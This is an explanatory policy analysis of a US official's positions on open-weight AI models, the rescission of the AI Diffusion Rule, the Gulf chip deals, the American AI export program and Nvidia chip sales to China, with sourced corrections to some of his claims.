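By July 2026, after Krishnan had left office, Chinese companies dominated open models. One of them, Moonshot, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 that month. Chan (2026) wrote in *The Beijing Brief* that it looked "almost as good as" the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that K3 cost a fraction as much to run as its American rivals and that the average performance gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones had shrunk to 3.3%.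 The article did not identify the data behind the 3.3% figure.

She also reported that the White House science office, where Krishnan had worked, and the Treasury were trying to restrict the release of open models on national security grounds. Her article names no official and quotes no draft order. But the accusations against Moonshot were public. The White House accused China of "large scale" theft from American companies in building its open models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original architecture.

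On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison, a widely read software developer, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and reads it as an attempt to head off a ban or limits. The signatories warned that restrictions at home would push more users towards Chinese systems, as Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*. They wanted America's leadership judged by how far an open ecosystem spreads through the economy rather than by any one frontier model, which is very close to Krishnan's own test.

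The signatories were more frank about the risks than Krishnan. They acknowledged that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They also asked for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying, rather than sweeping limits on distillation, which is a common technique.

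Most of the signatories also had something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and start-ups backed by Andreessen Horowitz, another signatory, can build on free models instead of paying for closed ones. The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic at first looked self-interested too, since both sell access to closed models and were preparing to list their shares.

OpenAI was missing from the letter's signatories for about a day. Constantin counted 25 signatories on 24 July, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (*Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). That day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary models (杨, *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*). By 17:03 Beijing time on 25 July, early morning in Washington, Xinhua listed OpenAI among 32 signatories. Less than two hours later, IT之家 put the total at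 35 (*OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家*, 2026). So OpenAI signed late on 24 July or early on 25 July, American time. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon.

In his podcast interview four days after the letter appeared, Krishnan said it was "absolutely important that America finds a way to win on open weight models". He said the American lead was small because developers can build open models very close to the frontier.

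The next official document came in August, when the White House science office published a national security technology strategy listing 15 critical technologies, including AI and autonomy. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the strategy's 24 pages. Little can be inferred from this omission.

The strategy states that its lists are not comprehensive. Open weights are also a way of releasing AI, not a separate technology like robotics. The science office still had to produce a separate AI plan, which will be a better guide to policy.

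## What was his case for exporting American chips and AI systems?

Krishnan wanted allies to buy as much American AI as they could, because a country that builds on American chips is less likely to build on Chinese ones. He defended only limited sales of older chips to China, partly to take business from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the angry ambassadors

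In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes 18 exempt allies, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, about 120 countries whose purchases were capped, and adversaries such as China and Russia that could not buy the chips. India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates were in the capped middle tier.

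The basic cap for a middle-tier country was roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, but orders of up to about 1,700 did not count towards it. A company that met strict security standards could also apply for a much larger allowance of its own.

Krishnan thought the rule would push these countries towards China. He told Law Disrupted that he had spent a day at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 talking to ambassadors, many of them "so angry" about American policy. In his paraphrase, they said their countries were helping the United States, but it still wouldn't sell them "something that a teenager in America can get access to".

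The resentment is plausible, since Poland is a NATO member and was in the same tier as most of the world. But companies did not have to comply with the rule until May, so the ambassadors in Paris were objecting mostly to restrictions that had not yet taken effect. Krishnan also listed the Five Eyes intelligence alliance among those who gained access under Trump, but America's four partners in it (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) were already exempt.

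Countries facing caps on American chips might not have turned to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. A middle-tier country would have struggled to find a Chinese supplier with chips to spare.

The argument is stronger for later years and for customers who want more than chips. According to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, Huawei sells governments data centres, cloud services, chips, training and maintenance as a package, and has been building relationships with customers in Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and the Middle East. A weaker chip can still appeal as part of an affordable package from a company that already runs much of the phone network.

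### What Trump rescinded, and when

Krishnan told Law Disrupted that in the first few weeks Trump "rescinded the executive order" that made it hard for allies to get American technology. The Diffusion Rule was a Commerce Department regulation, not an executive order. Krishnan seems to have confused it with a Biden executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day but which set no caps on chip sales to allies.

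The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau, which runs export controls for Commerce, told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

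A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, which would remain in effect until the department formally repealed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did so on 19 November 2026, more than four months after Krishnan left, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

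Krishnan is right about the practical result, since the caps were never enforced. But the eighteen months without a replacement caused problems. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new regulation, says it was unclear which parts of the old rule still applied, including parts that repeated earlier guidance. On 31 May 2026 the bureau had to confirm that Chinese-owned companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have bought Nvidia's newest chips without licences in the meantime, though Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

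The new regulation also brings back something like a second tier. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. The list is much shorter than Biden's 120 countries and there are no national caps, but a Brazilian ambassador could now make much the same complaint that Krishnan heard in Paris.

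### The Gulf agreements

The agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, was Krishnan's main example of the better approach. According to TBPN Digest, he described three parts:

- for every megawatt of data-centre capacity built in the UAE, Gulf investors would pay for a megawatt in the United States;
- American companies would run and maintain the vast majority of the GPUs;
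- physical checks would keep the chips from being moved elsewhere, and controls on remote access would stop users from "countries of concern" from reaching them over the internet.

He thought the first part had been lost in the press coverage, and stressed that it was new money.

Government documents broadly support him. According to a White House fact sheet from that week, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to protect American technology from diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. But it seems the UAE could meet the "finance" option by lending money to a data centre that was going to be built anyway. The fact sheet also promotes the acceleration of $1.4 trillion in investments that the UAE had already promised, so it is hard to tell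 how much of the money is new.

Critics worried about the Emirati partner, G42, which had worked with Huawei before it agreed under American pressure to remove Chinese equipment. They also feared that Chinese companies would rent the chips remotely, and that too much of the world's computing power would end up under an authoritarian government. Having American companies run the chips addresses the rental concern well, as long as those companies know who their customers are. It does less to address the concern about authoritarian control, because the buildings and power supply remain in the Gulf whoever runs the machines.

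Events in Southeast Asia have shown that these risks are real. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that authorities in Singapore and the United States have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in the region. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. None of this happened under a Gulf agreement. If anything, it supports Krishnan's insistence on checks and American operators, but it also shows how much depends on enforcement. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation in 2024, and the Treasury secretary said this November that the department had been late to restrict the sales.

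The deals grew slowly at first, then quickly. In November 2025 Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even at 3 kilowatts per chip, a high estimate, G42's allowance would draw about 105 megawatts, around 2% of the 5 gigawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. But American companies there get chips under separate licences.

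A much bigger authorisation followed a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, through 2028. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.) Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 can go to data centres run by American companies.

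If the buyers use their full allowances, American companies will operate two thirds of the chips in Qatar. That is a majority but not a vast one, and it is less than the four fifths that Reuters reported for the UAE in 2025. The Qatar announcement has security conditions like those in earlier Gulf deals, but it doesn't mention megawatt-for-megawatt investment and instead cites a $1.2 trillion economic partnership from the year before. So the deal follows Krishnan's template, with looser terms. These figures are also the most that companies may ship, and it will take years to see how many chips arrive.

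### Selling the whole stack

Gulf states have the money for data centres and officials who know what to ask for, but many other governments don't. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of the American AI technology stack, with the aim of selling those governments something closer to a finished product.

Under the order, groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. A package has to include:

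- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

The companies also name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they want. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments and the White House science office. The winners can then seek support such as loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, or investment and political risk insurance from the International Development Finance Corporation.

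Kratsios explained the thinking in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). In Trump's first term, he had tried to talk other governments out of buying Huawei's telecoms equipment, but found that the United States had no convenient package to offer instead. He said a company's technology chief can play cloud providers against each other, but a technology minister doesn't do that every day. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, asked why American companies needed help when customers were already waiting to buy their products. The stronger part of Kratsios's answer is financing, since a poor country may want American AI but be unable to pay for it.

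Kratsios made a rather different pitch to foreign buyers at the India summit in February 2026. He told them that American companies build the infrastructure and "it's yours", and that America wasn't pursuing "vendor-lock-in". Krishnan had told an American audience that the exports would make switching away very hard, and that American companies would run most of the GPUs in the UAE.

At the same summit, the administration promised to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages and announced a new World Bank fund to help with the cost, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Including a buyer's own companies makes the offer more attractive, but it also makes it easier for the buyer to switch away from American technology later.

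American companies were keen to join the US AI export program. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials were already worried about having too few staff to handle the work.

On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, 2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign customers from a "menu", and the companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Salesforce's package combines its cloud architecture, data tools and AI agents with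 models from Salesforce and others.

Stan's article mentions no foreign buyer or contract sum, so sixteen months after the order, the programme has mainly produced a list of approved suppliers. The Qatar deal came a week later as an agreement between governments, with no mention of the programme.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, for example, already had government customers in more than 30 countries. The best test will be whether the programme wins contracts that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, which a list of sellers can't show. A second phase, open to applications from 30 November, lets companies seek help with single deals without offering the full stack. That is practical, but it gives up part of the one-stop package that was supposed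 to set the programme apart.

### Selling older chips to China

China is a harder case because it is a rival as well as a customer. In May 2025 Krishnan told Bloomberg that broad, bipartisan concern remained about what might happen to GPUs once they were physically inside China. The administration had just blocked sales there of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold in China.

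By September, Krishnan was defending chip sales to China, including those of AMD's MI308. According to Broadband Breakfast, he said America was exporting only older technology in limited quantities and keeping the best for itself. He noted that Elon Musk alone planned to run a million of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips by early 2026. His public position had moved, in step with the administration, from stressing the danger of GPUs in China to defending some sales, though he could fairly say that his earlier worry was about better chips.

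How much weaker the H20 is depends on the task. Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which combines how many calculations it makes per second with the size of the numbers it works on. Processing performance matters most for training, while text generation is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory.

| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
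|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3.4 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8 |

On the first measure, a million Blackwells equal about 15 million H20s, which is Krishnan's point. On the second, the H20 outperforms the H100, which was used to train many of the leading models of 2024. Krishnan had described inference as central to the race, and the H20 is much better at inference than "way less powerful" suggests.

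The quantities weren't obviously small either. Nvidia said in May 2025 that the ban would cost it about $8 billion in H20 revenue in one quarter.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, this time for a 25% cut. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips but has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance. The Commerce Department set conditions in January, including capping sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Krishnan's September 2025 defence doesn't cover this sale very well.

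The rapid spread of Chinese open models supports Amodei's objection that even older chips help Chinese companies build better models, though it doesn't show how much of their progress came from these sales.

The administration now accepts part of his reasoning. The November 2026 regulation requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 330 B200s or 760 H200s. Online shops and social media companies can still rent more than that to run their recommendation systems. By Krishnan's market-share test, turning away a paying customer for American chips is a loss, but the bureau evidently thinks this loss is worth taking.

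### Did the sales hold Huawei back?

Krishnan replied to Amodei that the exports took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its progress, Axios reported. When a Chinese company buys an Nvidia chip instead of a Huawei one, Huawei has less to spend on research, and fewer developers write software for its chips.

This can work only if Chinese companies are free to buy from Nvidia and Huawei has unsold chips when they do, and both conditions are doubtful.

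That same week in September, Beijing told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that China's leaders might have been persuaded by Krishnan's argument. The order does support his case, since Beijing would have little reason to keep Nvidia out if its sales did Huawei no harm. But it also means that Beijing can stop the export policy from working whenever it likes. Sacks said in December that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted its own semiconductor industry.

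Kessler's figure bears on the second condition. If Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025 and China wanted far more, Huawei could sell every chip it made, and an extra Nvidia sale would add to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The argument for exports becomes stronger as Huawei's production catches up with demand.

Chinese chipmakers were still far behind Nvidia in 2025, when it was selling AI chips by the million. This supports Krishnan's claim that America was well ahead in chips. It also suggests that China was short of the chips he was willing to sell it.

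The government's 15% or 25% cut of Nvidia's sales in China fits awkwardly with this argument. Axios pointed out that if taking revenue from Huawei slows it down, taking revenue from Nvidia should slow Nvidia down too. Nvidia is far too profitable for this to matter much, but the fee has little to do with winning market share.

Developers have adapted DeepSeek's models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and open code lets others do the same. This is the Chinese stack of models and chips that Sacks wanted to beat. Selling China older Nvidia chips may have delayed this stack but did not prevent it.
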